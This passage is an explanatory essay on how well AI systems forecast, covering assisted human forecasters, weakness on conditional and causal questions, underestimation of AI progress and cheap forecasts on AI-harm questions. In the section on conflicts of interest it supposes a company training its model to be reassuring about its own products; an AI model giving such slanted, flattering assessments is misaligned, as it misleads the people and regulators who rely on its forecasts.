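The best AI systems are probably about as accurate as a good group of human forecasters on yes-or-no questions that resolve within months. There is much less evidence that they are more accurate.

### People who forecast with an AI assistant

In one trial with 991 participants, people who could consult an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group. That gain is much larger than the gains from training in the Good Judgment Project, although the two studies used different questions. GPT-4 Turbo is much less capable than today's models, which might help more, or might forecast so well that people lower the accuracy by overruling them.

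Skilled forecasters already use AI assistants. De Neufville writes that an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and that one read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a Metaculus question. But if most forecasters on a panel consult the same assistant, they share its mistakes, and pooling their forecasts can't remove those.

### Can AI forecast harm from AI?

Questions about AI harm are often conditional, such as how much safer the world would be if every seller of synthetic DNA had to screen its customers. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

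Even a good conditional forecast may not tell a government what effect a policy would have. Suppose an official asks how likely a deadly AI event is if Congress passes a strict AI law. The answer might be high even if the law would save lives, because Congress is most likely to pass such a law when AI already looks dangerous. The Institute is using a computer strategy game to test whether AI can tell causation from correlation, because researchers can replay the game from the same point with only one thing changed.

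AI systems also seem to underestimate AI, as people do. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, which Astral Codex Ten counts as one of their failures. One miss at 5% is weak evidence, and several misses could all come from the same mistake about the speed of progress. But AI could plausibly make that mistake, because a model learns about AI mostly from text written before it existed, so its information about what AI can do is always somewhat out of date. Searching the news helps only if the system gives enough weight to what it finds.

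Telling an AI system to assume short timelines doesn't fix this. According to the Institute's researchers, the system just raises its estimates on every AI question, without working out what those timelines would lead to. Averaging several models' forecasts may not help much either, since the models have learned from much of the same writing about AI.

Some AI forecasts also involve a conflict of interest, because many AI forecasters run on models from the companies whose products they would have to judge. A company could train its model to be reassuring about its own products. Outsiders could detect this by comparing rival companies' models on questions that have resolved, but hardly any questions about serious harm have resolved.

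For the same reason, good scores on ForecastBench are weak evidence about AI's forecasts of a catastrophe in 2050. Competent AI forecasters are too new to have a record over several years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one study in which human experts beat simple base rates over 25 years on some types of question, though their forecasts were much less accurate than those for two years or less. Nobody can yet run the same test on AI without removing everything a model knows about the years being forecast.

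AI forecasters are more likely to help with the steps between a capability and a harm. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At $5 each, $10,000 would buy 2,000 forecasts on questions such as whether another company will disclose that its agents broke into an outside system, or how fast a new hacking ability will reach freely available models. Organisers could score those forecasts within months, and scoring them separately from questions about sport and share prices would show whether AI's forecasting skill extends to questions about AI.
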